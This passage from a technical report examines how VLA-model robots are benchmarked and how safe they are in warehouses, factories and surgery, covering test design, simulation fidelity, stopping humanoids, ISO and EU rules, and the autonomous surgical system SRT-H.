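| LIBERO, original tasks | 97.0% |
| LIBERO with 22 kinds of disturbance | 62.7% |
| VLA-Arena, all three levels | 44% |
| RoboDojo, simulated | 6.9% |
| RoboDojo, real robots | 12.8% |

These figures don't contradict each other, because the versions of π0.5 had different training for different tests and the tasks vary in difficulty. But nobody could have predicted the last figure from the first. A success rate describes how a model performs on a particular set of tasks, and a warehouse manager's tasks will differ from the ones in these tests.

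### How the choice of tasks shapes the score

In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine general-purpose language models, none of them VLA models, control a simulated humanoid. The firm's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task, from which it could keep only its notes and code, and was then scored on ten new scenes per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. The models directed the robot by writing code while a separate controller kept it balanced, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

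Forty of Astra's 61 successes came from four tasks that it never failed: walking to a goal, playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. It succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes on the other six tasks. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the nine models put five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts. If the designers had replaced the piano and the abacus with two more tasks like the laundry, Astra's total might have been 41. In a separate experiment, the models had to handle a dish and had information that it was fragile. Seven of the nine broke it at least once. The main score does not count these breakages.

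Specialised robot models have uneven skills too. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time, but tied a rubbish bag only 44% of the time and sealed a ziplock bag 40% of the time. A video of one successful attempt at each task would not show the difference.

The mix of tasks can also decide which model ranks first. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than GPT-6.2, briefly led RoboDojo's simulated leaderboard. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that it did very well on tasks requiring general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, and poorly on precise movements. A couple more precision tasks might have put another model first. Astra also paused for seconds between movements, which Understanding Robots'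 *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* calls far too slow for most robot work.

Even on a fixed set of tasks, the result depends on how engineers connect the model to the robot. Laurente-Ticong describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with its original control software and in all 10 with improved software, which also cut the time to about a quarter. Leaving out the robot's body can also change the result greatly. In a simulated test called Robots' Last Exam, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 of 16 jobs when it controlled free-floating grippers. When the grippers belonged to a realistic two-armed robot, none of the nine models completed any jobs, according to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* (2026).

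### Testing policies in generated video

Ordinary simulators use physical rules to calculate how objects move, so engineers have to specify the shape, weight and friction of everything in the scene. A learned simulator, like the world model that SafeDojo uses for training, avoids this by generating video. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) built one from Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2. They trained it further on robot recordings until it could generate what the robot's four cameras would show next, given the current camera images and a planned sequence of arm positions.

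The researchers tested a policy by giving it a starting image and an instruction. For eight seconds, the policy chose its next movements, the video generator produced the resulting images, and the policy responded to them. People then watched the video and judged whether the policy had succeeded at the task. The researchers could add a toy or a pair of scissors to a scene by editing only the first image.

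They compared the predictions with real results for eight versions of one VLA model, using 80 matched combinations of scene and instruction. The generator ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. To measure errors in ranking, they took each policy $i$, found every policy $j$ that the simulator had placed on the wrong side of it, and noted the largest real gap between them. The average of these gaps is the mean maximum rank violation:

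$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\,\big|R_i-R_j\big|\cdot\mathbb{1}[\,i,j\text{ in the wrong order}\,],$$

where $R$ is the real success rate. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time, and the simulator predicts 40%, 20% and 30%. Only the last two are in the wrong order, and they are 10 points apart, so the measure is $(0+0.1+0.1)/3\approx0.07$. That is close to a perfect zero, although every predicted rate is 20 to 40 points too low.

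The generator also correctly predicted which changes to a scene would hurt one policy most, ranking unfamiliar target objects first, then new backgrounds, then irrelevant objects, with a rank violation of 0.06. Predicted and real rates rose together almost linearly, so a developer could test a few policies on real robots and use the results to correct the predictions for the others. The correction should hold for similar scenes, but there is little reason to trust it in a building that looks quite different.

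Choromanski and colleagues also looked for dangerous behaviour. Their method shows what a policy does, whereas the ASIMOV tests score answers about fixed scenes. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand beside the block. When told to close a laptop, it closed it on a pair of scissors. Both behaviours occurred again when the researchers rebuilt the scenes with real props.

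This method is a good way to find hazards without hurting anyone. It does not measure how often they will occur, because the researchers deliberately built hazards into the scenes. The generator also sometimes made objects appear from nowhere and had trouble simulating contact, especially with small objects. Many robot injuries would involve contact, so a generator that simulated it inaccurately could make a harmful movement look safe.

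### Comparing simulated and real rankings

RoboDojo provides a harder test of whether simulation predicts real performance, because its simulated and real tasks differ and its policies come from many developers. Ten policies have scores on both its simulation and real-robot leaderboards. The two leaderboards agree on the order of 31 of the 45 possible pairs, compared with about half expected from guessing. Among the ten, π0.5 came first on both leaderboards, while InternVLA-A1 came second on the real robots and eighth in simulation.

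Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since each policy had only 180 real trials and InternVLA-A1 succeeded in just 13 of them. Chen and colleagues also point to causes that a simulator captures poorly, including camera noise, calibration errors and motor delays. The evidence supports using a simulator to rank similar policies on closely matched scenes. For unrelated policies on different tasks, a simulated ranking is still somewhat useful, but it isn't reliable enough for a buyer to choose between two close competitors.

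Blind comparisons on real robots avoid the simulator altogether. An evaluator sets up a scene, runs two policies on the same instruction without knowing which is which, and records which did better. Laboratories with different tables and lighting can pool their verdicts, because both policies in a pair face the same conditions. A common way to turn the verdicts into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy a strength $s$ and assumes that

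$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

The strengths estimated from blind comparisons can show which of two policies is better, but they don't measure success rates, so they can't show whether either policy is good. Suppose the evaluators count only whether each policy finished the task, and discard ties. The better policy wins about 67% of the remaining comparisons whether the two succeed 2% and 1% of the time or 99% and 98% of the time.

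Outsiders can't check even the ranking of many leading American models. Understanding Robots reports that almost no one has independently tested the top US systems, which the public knows mostly from company videos and blog posts.

### What would show that a test predicts rare harm

None of these comparisons checks a predicted rate of harm against an observed one, and many benchmarks hardly measure harm. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) finds that they usually reduce safety to occasional collisions or infer it from task success. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) lists VLA-Arena as covering physical safety but not semantic safety or robots working close to people. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) objects that household benchmarks judge only where the objects end up and ignore what happened on the way.

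Trials on real robots reveal more than simulation does. In RoboDojo, a policy called DM0 moved so erratically on the real arms that people had to watch it closely or step in, whereas in simulation such movements might only have lowered its score. But real trials can still miss rare failures. A policy that swings its arm into a worker's space once in 1,000 runs has an 84% chance of completing 180 trials without doing so.

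Researchers could run a direct experiment on events of about that frequency. They would freeze several policies and choose an event that stands in for injury, such as pressing on an instrumented dummy hand harder than the limit for human hands. They would draw scenes at random from recordings of a working warehouse, use a simulator to predict how often each policy would cause the event, and publish the predictions. Staff who hadn't seen the predictions would then stage the same scenes with real robot arms and dummies.

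If an event occurs once in 1,000 runs on average, a policy would need about 10,000 real runs to produce ten events, enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of about two. Understanding Robots reports that the startup Pantograph took a day and a half to complete 160 trials on six robots. At that pace, 10,000 runs would take about three months per policy. If the rate were one in a million, producing ten events would take more than 250 years.

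Researchers could save time by staging mostly the scenes that the simulator rates as dangerous. But they would also have to sample the scenes it rates as safe, because those would include hazards it can't represent. If 3,000 runs in scenes rated as safe produced no event, the event rate there could still be as high as one in 1,000, and those scenes might make up nearly all of the robot's work.

For rarer events, researchers can only compare predictions with what happens to robots already in use. If a simulator predicts that one warehouse will have five times as many near misses per hour as another, the operators can count the near misses at both. Agreement across many sites would be good evidence that the simulator predicts near misses. To predict injuries from these results, researchers would have to assume that injuries rise and fall with near misses, which only injury records from working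 robots could confirm.

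## Warehouses and factories: whether separating or stopping the robot protects people

Nearly all injury records from working robots concern conventional machines. Employers in the United States must report amputations and hospital admissions to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator. Nathan Sanders, Elif Şener and Karen Chen searched these reports for 2015 to 2022 and found 77 accidents involving robots. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mostly amputating fingers or breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet.

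Keeping people away from a moving robot, or stopping it when they come near, should prevent most injuries of this kind. How well stopping works depends on what happens to the machine and its load afterwards.

### How each machine injures people

A fixed arm can strike or trap a person. After a blow the body usually moves away, so limiting the arm's speed limits the injury. If the arm presses someone against a table, the force lasts until the motors stop or reverse, and a slow arm with strong motors can still crush a chest. Engineers therefore try to leave at least 50 cm between a moving arm and the nearest wall, enough room for a person.

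A VLA model makes it harder to separate people from the robot. A programmed arm follows a path that an engineer can trace on a floor plan, but a VLA arm may move anywhere its joints allow. Engineers therefore have to treat its whole reach as dangerous or confine it with position limits enforced outside the model. A fence around the full reach takes up more floor space, but it protects people as well as it would with any other arm, whatever the model outputs.

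Mobile robots run into people, roll over their feet and pin them against racks. Under ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, manufacturers use two cylinders to test the sensors that detect people. One is 20 cm in diameter and 60 cm long and lies on the floor, roughly like a fallen person. The other is 7 cm in diameter and 40 cm high, like a lower leg. Neither represents an arm reaching down from a ladder.

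Any robot that lifts things can also drop them, and a sudden stop can be the cause. Suppose a suction gripper can hold 150 newtons and carries a 10 kg box, which weighs 98 newtons. If the arm is lowering the box and brakes at 6 m/s², the gripper has to hold

$$10\times(9.8+6)=158\ \text{N},$$

so the box comes loose. From 1.5 metres up, it lands at about 5.4 m/s. Engineers can fit a stronger gripper or make the arm brake more gently, but gentler braking lengthens the protective distance. They also have to keep people out from under the load, since stopping the arm does nothing about a box that is already falling.

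### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Engineers classify stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts it immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under power and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest but leaves the power on. Many fixed arms have spring-applied brakes that engage when the power is cut, so the arm stays still even without power.

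A two-legged robot with such brakes would freeze like a shop mannequin. It might stay up if its weight happened to be over its feet, but in mid-stride it would topple. Without brakes its legs would fold. For a rough idea of the danger, treat the robot as a rigid rod of length $L$ that tips over from nearly upright. Its head hits the floor at

$$v=\sqrt{3gL},$$

or about 7 m/s if the robot is 1.7 m tall. Starting from a lean of five degrees, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds, which doesn't give a person beside it long to notice and move. A robot of 68 kg releases about 570 joules on the way down. The force limit for a robot arm's brief contact with the chest, by comparison, corresponds to only about 1.6 joules. A person under the robot would absorb just part of the 570 joules, but even a small part could do serious harm.

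A humanoid therefore needs something like a category 1 stop, in which it can put both feet down, secure its load and kneel or lower its body before cutting the power. Agility announced a category 1 stop for its humanoid Digit in 2025. Such a stop works if the robot is in good order and is stopping because a person is nearby. But it may take a second or two, during which the robot needs power, working joints, a working balance controller and free floor to kneel on. If the emergency is a failed leg motor, the robot may fall anyway. Backup power and duplicate sensors make a fall less likely, but a humanoid has no equivalent of the spring-loaded brake.

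In *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, Novanta, which takes part in the ISO working group on the subject, identifies this dependence on continuous control as the challenge that sets legged robots apart from fixed ones. VLA models may add to that challenge. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the company's newest VLA model controls a humanoid's whole body and balances its centre of gravity while it steps, squats and bends. If a safety layer disconnects a model that is keeping the robot upright, another controller has to take over in mid-movement.

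Keeping people out of range is simpler. Digit began paid work in 2024 at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO, where it carried plastic totes in an area closed to people. Such an area has to be larger than one around a robot arm, because a robot 1.7 m tall can fall 1.7 m in any direction. Adding 1.7 m to the protective distance of 1.09 m calculated earlier for an arm with a fast scanner makes the circle's area about six and a half times as large.

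### What the published figures count

Nomagic, a Warsaw company that makes robots to pick goods in online retailers' warehouses, provides some of the best public evidence about VLA models in everyday commercial use. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's claim that its VLA model cut human interventions caused by the robot by about half.

An intervention here means the robot has stalled and a person has to come and help. Fewer stalls should make the site safer, because people get hurt when they reach into machines. But the figure measures stalls, not injuries. It leaves out cases where the robot swings too close to someone and keeps going, and it would also fall if the robot more often continued when it should ask for help. The number of remaining interventions also depends on the starting rate. Nomagic (2026) gives a speed of 450 boxes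 an hour for its Shoebox Picker. At that speed, a person would have to help 4.5 times an hour if the robot stalled once per 100 boxes, and about once every 22 hours if it stalled once per 10,000.

Some of these robots run when few people are around. Nomagic (2026) announced in May that the Swiss retailer Brack.Alltron was extending its use of VLA systems in a warehouse where Nomagic's robots already worked nights and Sundays. A nearly empty building keeps people and robots apart fairly well, but whoever answers a call for help there may be working alone.

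Nomagic is also installing up to 50 robots for the fashion retailer Zalando. Nomagic's chief scientist, Markus Wulfmeier, who previously worked on Gemini Robotics at Google DeepMind, calls the Shoebox Picker's design "far more robust and better controllable than humanoid designs". He has a commercial interest in that comparison, but the Shoebox Picker is easier to stop safely than a humanoid because an arm on a fixed base doesn't fall over.

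Picking accuracy is even weaker evidence of safety. *机器人干活，AI当厂长！这家巨头要造下一代自主智能仓* (梦瑶, 2026) describes a pilot at Schneider Electric's logistics centre in Shanghai with an unstaffed picking station from the Chinese company Geek+. The station worked twice as fast as people and with over 99.99% accuracy, or fewer than one wrong pick in 10,000. This figure measures only how often the station picks the right item, so it would be the same even if the robot arm narrowly missed somebody every day.

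The best-known factory result comes from Mercedes-Benz, where Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from Apptronik, worked on active production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It used a model that Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November. The robot took loose metal brackets out of bins and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed. Infobae reports that it succeeded 96% of the time in what Google DeepMind describes as a pilot.

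Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) adds that the system can correct deviations without human help. Neither that article nor UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* gives the number of attempts or how often a person stepped in. Without the number of attempts, readers can't tell how precise the success rate is. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could be between about 80% and 99.9%, at 95% confidence. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would be roughly 95% to 97%. The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. A robot that places each bracket correctly 96% of the time would fill a tray of ten without an error only about 66% of the time, if the errors were independent.

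The result applies only to this task, for which the developers trained the model for several extra weeks. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that in July, the previous Gemini Robotics model succeeded 78.9% of the time at sorting varied tools into kits with two-fingered grippers, and 32% of the time at a dustpan task with Apollo's five-fingered hands. Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, expects the remaining 4% of failures on repetitive work to be hard to eliminate, UA.News reports. Parada describes a trade-off between doing one job accurately and being able to do many.

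Jeff Cardenas, who runs Apptronik, says the company built Apollo to work alongside people. The 96% figure doesn't measure how well Apollo does that. Most of the failures were probably brackets that slipped or ended up in the wrong place.

Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the two companies will expand their trials of Apollo in working warehouses from 2027. The robots will pick goods, move cases and totes, pack and sort. If the trials meet agreed targets for safety, productivity and operations, the first deployment should begin in North America in late 2027, with up to 1,000 robots deployed worldwide over four years.

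Setting safety targets before the trials is good practice, but trials of a realistic size can't rule out a serious rate of injury. Suppose ten robots each worked 5,000 hours in a year without hurting anyone. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as six injuries per 100,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 robots working the same hours would injure 300 people a year. To justify the larger fleet, GXO and Apptronik will also need evidence about near misses, falls and stopping performance.

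### Deaths, injuries and lawsuits

Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 robot-related deaths in American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker. Many happened during maintenance, when a technician may have to be inside the fence with the arm powered on to find out what is wrong with it.

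In November 2023, a robot arm at a vegetable distribution centre in South Korea killed an employee of a robotics company who had come to check its sensor. News agencies reported that the arm, which handled boxes of peppers, gripped him as if he were a box and pushed him against a conveyor belt. A working interlock that kept the arm still while anyone was inside its area would have saved him, and better recognition might have too.

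Recent American cases involving machines simpler than robots show how such protection fails. In November 2025 a worker died in a conveyor system at a US Postal Service distribution centre in Michigan. CBS News' *USPS fined amid investigation into worker's death at Michigan distribution center* (2026) lists five citations from OSHA, including one for failing to train workers in lockout, the practice of locking a machine's power off while someone works on it. A few months earlier, a worker at a concrete plant had died after entering an unprotected part of a block-stacking machine. Secard's *OSHA cites Adonel Concrete for $58,604 after worker fatality* (2026) reports that OSHA found missing guards and poor lockout there as well. The methods for preventing both deaths were decades old, and people working on a jammed VLA robot would depend on the same precautions even if the robot had an excellent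 safety layer.

Plaintiffs in two lawsuits make further allegations, which courts may not have tested. In one, a former technician at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, alleges that a Fanuc arm, a conventional industrial robot, struck him in 2023 while he was helping to take it apart. The other, filed in November 2025 against the humanoid maker Figure AI, is more relevant because Figure controls its robots with a VLA model called Helix. Figure's former head of product safety alleges that the company dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denies the allegations and says it dismissed him for poor performance.

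The suit against Figure alleges a danger but no injury to a worker, and none of the deaths and injuries above is known to have involved a VLA model. This is only weak evidence that VLA robots are safe, because few of them worked near people during the years the injury studies cover. OSHA's injury reports also describe an accident in a few sentences and needn't mention what software controlled the robot, so a regulator could already have a case involving a VLA model on file without being able to find it.

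### Which rules apply to which machine

| Machine | ISO standard | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed industrial arm | 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | Revised in 2025 |
| Driverless industrial truck | 3691-4 | Published |
| Other industrial mobile robot that stays upright without power | 26058-1 | Working draft |
| Industrial robot that must balance | 25785-1 | Committee draft |
| Service robot outside industry | 13482 | Published |

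Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper, the fence and the task. The 2025 edition states the requirements for protective functions more explicitly than the 2011 edition did and adds cybersecurity requirements. Part 2 now also includes the force and pressure limits for contact with people. Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*, an anonymous web guide, notes that the new edition uses the term "collaborative applications" instead of collaborative robots, or "cobots". This is an improvement, because an arm that is otherwise gentle becomes dangerous when it holds a knife. But the focus on applications suits VLA models badly, since the integrator has to assess a particular application and the buyer may want a robot that takes on new ones every week.

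These rules don't properly cover humanoids. BSI, the British standards body, explained in its notice of the proposal for ISO 25785-1 that ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, the truck standard excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. ISO 26058-1, the draft standard for other industrial mobile robots, also excludes balancing machines. It is still a working draft, an earlier stage than ISO 25785-1 has reached.

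In June 2026, ISO listed ISO 25785-1 as starting consultation on its committee draft. The document covers robots that need active control to stay balanced, whatever their number of legs or wheels, in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely, such as a remotely steered humanoid. It also excludes hazards from inherently dangerous loads, such as acids or molten metal, so it won't resolve the semantic hazards that VLA models introduce. A separate Part 2 will set requirements for integrating such robots into a workplace.

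Humanoid Liability estimates that Part 1 will appear in 2027. DIN began a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a European standard as well. GXO and Apptronik also plan to start their trials in 2027, so they may have to deploy robots before the second half of the standard, which covers integration, exists.

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, manufacturers can't self-certify safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, even if they follow the official standards. An independent body must assess these components. The same applies to a learned safety system inside a larger machine, but the independent assessment then covers only that system.

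Whether a robot needs the outside assessment depends on what its learned part does. A VLA model that picks shoeboxes behind a conventional scanner performs no safety function, so it wouldn't need the assessment even if, like Nomagic's platform, it "continuously learns from live operations". A network that decides whether an arm must stop for a person is much more likely to need it. But the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and a manufacturer might argue that a network with fixed weights stops evolving once it is on sale. That argument would exempt many learned human detectors, although a fixed network can fail to detect a kneeling worker just as easily as one that keeps learning.

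Other requirements apply to the control system. Machinery with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times. Position limits can enforce a movement space, but a defined task is harder to enforce on a robot sold for its ability to attempt whatever someone asks. Under the regulation, a company can also take on the manufacturer's legal duties if it changes a machine's software after sale in a way the manufacturer didn't plan, and the change creates a risk that requires new protective measures. A warehouse operator that retrains a robot on its own stock would need to check whether this applies.

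### What remains when people share the space

For a fixed arm behind a fence, an independent safety layer protects people from nearly all of the risk of being struck or crushed during normal operation. This holds however badly the VLA model behaves, provided that the fence encloses the arm's full reach and the interlocks work. The remaining danger comes mostly from going inside the fence to clear jams and make repairs, and from thrown objects and harmful contents. A better VLA model can help by causing fewer jams, so Nomagic's result matters for safety even though it doesn't measure injuries.

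Wheeled robots come close to this if they move slowly enough for their scanners to detect a person and their brakes to stop them in time. They share aisles with people by design, so protection depends on the sensors detecting any part of a body in the robot's path, including an arm reaching down from a ladder. Marked lanes and one-way aisles reduce how often people and robots meet.

The safety layer covers much less for humanoids. Detecting a person and ordering a stop is no harder than with an arm, but nobody has publicly shown, in counted trials, how reliably a humanoid can lower itself from any posture while holding a load. Until a manufacturer does, the area around the robot has to stay clear of people, which removes much of the reason for buying a human-shaped machine.

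Sharing space also gives managers a reason to relax the protection. If someone walks past a robot every two minutes and each stop lasts ten seconds, the robot loses about 8% of its working time. A manager can accept the loss, move the walkway, shrink the protective zone, or use cameras and a neural network to determine which passers-by the robot should stop for. The last two options recover the lost time, but people's safety then depends on more accurate perception. No protective zone works for a robot that hands things to people, because they have to come within its reach. They also depend on the model to offer a box cutter by its handle.

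## Surgery: whether a supervising surgeon makes an autonomous robot safe

A surgical robot has to cut into the patient, whereas a warehouse robot handing someone a box cutter only has to bring the blade near them. The surgical robot is in contact with the patient for much of the operation, and it cannot do its job without damaging tissue.

Limits on force don't help much either. A surgeon removing a gallbladder has to cut the small duct that drains it. Scissors need roughly as much force for that duct as for the main bile duct close by, which the patient can't do without. The force is also tiny by factory standards. One newton is less than 1% of what ISO/TS 15066 lets a robot press on a hand, but along a blade edge 10 mm long and 0.01 mm wide it produces a pressure of

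$$\frac{1\ \text{N}}{10\ \text{mm}\times 0.01\ \text{mm}}=10\ \text{N/mm}^2,$$

about a hundred times atmospheric pressure.

A force limit can keep a gripper from tearing the liver while lifting it. Surgeons who operate through a robot also benefit from feeling how hard they pull. Nordqvist's *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (2026) reports that da Vinci 5, the newest robot from the market leader Intuitive, received European clearance for force feedback in September.

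Engineers can also program zones that an instrument may not enter. This works well for bone, which stays where the scan showed it. But the liver moves a centimetre or more as the patient breathes and shifts again when someone lifts it, so a boundary drawn on a scan taken before surgery would be in the wrong place. The robot would need a continuously updated map of the anatomy, which a learned model would probably have to produce.

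### Hazards inside the patient

Much of the research on autonomous surgery uses gallbladder removal. The surgeon works through small incisions, with long instruments and a camera on a tube. Two small vessels, the cystic duct and the cystic artery, connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body. The surgeon closes each with clips, cuts between the clips and peels the gallbladder off the liver.

The best-known serious error in gallbladder removal is mistaking the main bile duct for the cystic duct. Surgeons guard against it by clearing away tissue until they can see that only two structures enter the gallbladder, a check they call the critical view of safety. A robot with perfect aim would still injure the main bile duct if it mistook it for the cystic duct.

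Bleeding changes the task during an operation. A robot that was about to place a clip now has to find and close the source of the bleeding, which the blood hides. Instruments that cut with heat also produce smoke, and fluid splashes onto the lens. The surgeon usually sees the operation through the same camera as the robot, so a dirty lens can block the view of the model, its runtime monitor and the surgeon at the same time.

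Stopping the robot can also be dangerous. If the scissors freeze halfway through an artery, the artery bleeds. If a gripper freezes while holding the liver, breathing moves the organ against the metal, and if the gripper lets go instead, the liver may drop and cover the spot that needs attention. Each step therefore needs its own safe state, and for some steps, finishing is safer than stopping partway.

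### How much of an operation cleared robots perform

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records from 2015 to 2023 and found 49 surgical robots, which they sorted on a five-level scale of autonomy (*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*). *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* describes the upper levels of the scale in more detail.

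| Level | What the robot does | Cleared robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for one task | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Also generates a plan for the individual patient | 3 |
| 4, high autonomy | Performs whole procedures with minimal human intervention | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | Operates without human involvement | 0 |

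The level 3 robots mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. Only two of the 49 robots had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions. Those features helped with jobs such as moving the camera and measuring distances, and none was a VLA model that decided where to cut.

Other authors number the levels differently. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a January 2026 review, puts most commercial systems at level 0, while Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put robots that mill bone at level 4. How the surgeon and robot divide the work is more informative than the level number. An international technical report on autonomous medical equipment, which *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarises, separates four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing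 it and monitoring the result. With a da Vinci, the surgeon does the thinking for all four. A bone-milling robot generates a plan, the surgeon approves it, and the robot then executes it while the surgeon monitors the cutting.

Gumbs and colleagues argue that medicine has already accepted autonomous machines. Lasers reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence, and implanted defibrillators deliver shocks with no clinician involved. They acknowledge that this autonomy is programmed rather than learned, which makes assurance much easier. The surgeon fixes the eye in place and sets the parameters before the laser fires, so engineers know what the machine will do. A VLA model operating in the abdomen would work on moving tissue, and its actions would not be set in advance.

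### Robots that a surgeon controls

In July 2026, *Nature* published *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026), in which a humanoid robot removed the gallbladders of two live pigs. A surgeon at a console controlled every movement of the instruments. The robot was a Unitree G1, a comparatively cheap general-purpose model, and it held manual surgical tools.

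UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes one of the operations as performed by two humanoids side by side. But according to the paper, the second humanoid held the camera and tissue only briefly, and a human assistant did most of that work in both operations. The university also quotes a surgeon on the team as saying the humanoid was just as precise as a specialised surgical robot. In bench tests, the instrument tip strayed 1.3 mm from a straight line on average but 10.4 mm from a circle 80 mm across. The error for surgical robots in clinical use is about 1 mm.

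The geometry makes precision hard. The instrument pivots where it enters the body, so an error in the angle grows along the shaft. If the tip is 15 cm beyond the pivot, an error of one degree moves it by

$$150\ \text{mm}\times\tan 1^\circ\approx 2.6\ \text{mm}.$$

A da Vinci holds this pivot mechanically, whereas the humanoid had to estimate the pivot's position with a camera while the pig breathed and the robot's base drifted. When the estimate was too far off, the team held the instruments still and recalibrated. They had to set up or reposition the robot eight times in the first operation and four in the second. The delay between the surgeon's hand and the instrument was 156 milliseconds, slightly above the usual desirable limit of 150 in surgical robotics. Surgeons clipped the vessels by hand because no clip applier fitted the robot. Some bile spilled in the second operation and the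 liver bed bled, and the surgeon controlled both.

The trials show that an expert can compensate for a slow and inaccurate machine, but they provide no evidence about what the humanoid would do by itself. Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in a similar study, *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*, where they write that the operator met the cognitive demands "for now".

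The public record of injuries also comes from surgeon-controlled robots. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports that the FDA received between 2000 and 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Broken or burnt pieces of instruments fell into patients, electricity arced from the tools, and instruments moved without a command. In about a tenth of the events, the team had to restart the system, finish without the robot or postpone the operation. A VLA model controlling the same hardware would be subject to all these faults.

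AI in the operating room has mainly provided information to surgeons. In February 2026, Reuters examined reports about TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries before the manufacturer added AI in 2021, and at least 100 afterward. In some cases, the system allegedly showed an instrument in the wrong place, and two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to an artery. The reports are unconfirmed, and the company that now owns TruDi says no credible evidence links its AI to the injuries.

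These reports are most useful as a list of hazards for a safety case to address. Nobody can calculate a failure rate for VLA models from them, because no VLA model generated the movements and the reports don't count the operations that went well. Hospitals also leave many incidents unreported, and they may report more once a product attracts attention.

### How SRT-H clipped and cut

The Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer is the strongest demonstration of learned surgery so far. Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins, Stanford and the company Optosurgical presented it in *Science Robotics* as *SRT-H* (2025). It controls a da Vinci robot through the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal, dividing the work between two networks.

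Every three seconds, the upper network, or language policy, processes the five most recent camera images. It produces an instruction for the next step (such as "place second clip on left tube"), a corrective instruction (such as "move right arm to the right"), and a flag that indicates whether a correction is needed. The lower network receives the corrective instruction if the flag is on and the ordinary instruction if it is off.

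The lower network combines that sentence with images from the main camera and two wrist cameras, and generates about two seconds of movement. It is a VLA model by this report's definition, though a small one. It uses a ready-made image encoder and a compact language encoder instead of the large backbone of a model like π0.5.

Both networks learned by imitation from about 17 hours of recorded work on 34 gallbladders taken from pigs. The project page lists approximately 18,000 demonstrations, while *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives roughly 16,000. Some demonstrations began with a deliberate mistake, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover from it. These address the compounding errors of imitation learning by teaching the robot to handle situations that a flawless demonstrator would never enter.

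Kim and colleagues then tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders it had not seen, and it completed all 17 steps on each. People loaded new clips and changed tools when the robot paused for them, as a surgical nurse would, but nobody corrected its movements. The robot corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. In one recorded case, the clip applier was about to close around both tubes, and the language policy redirected it to one.

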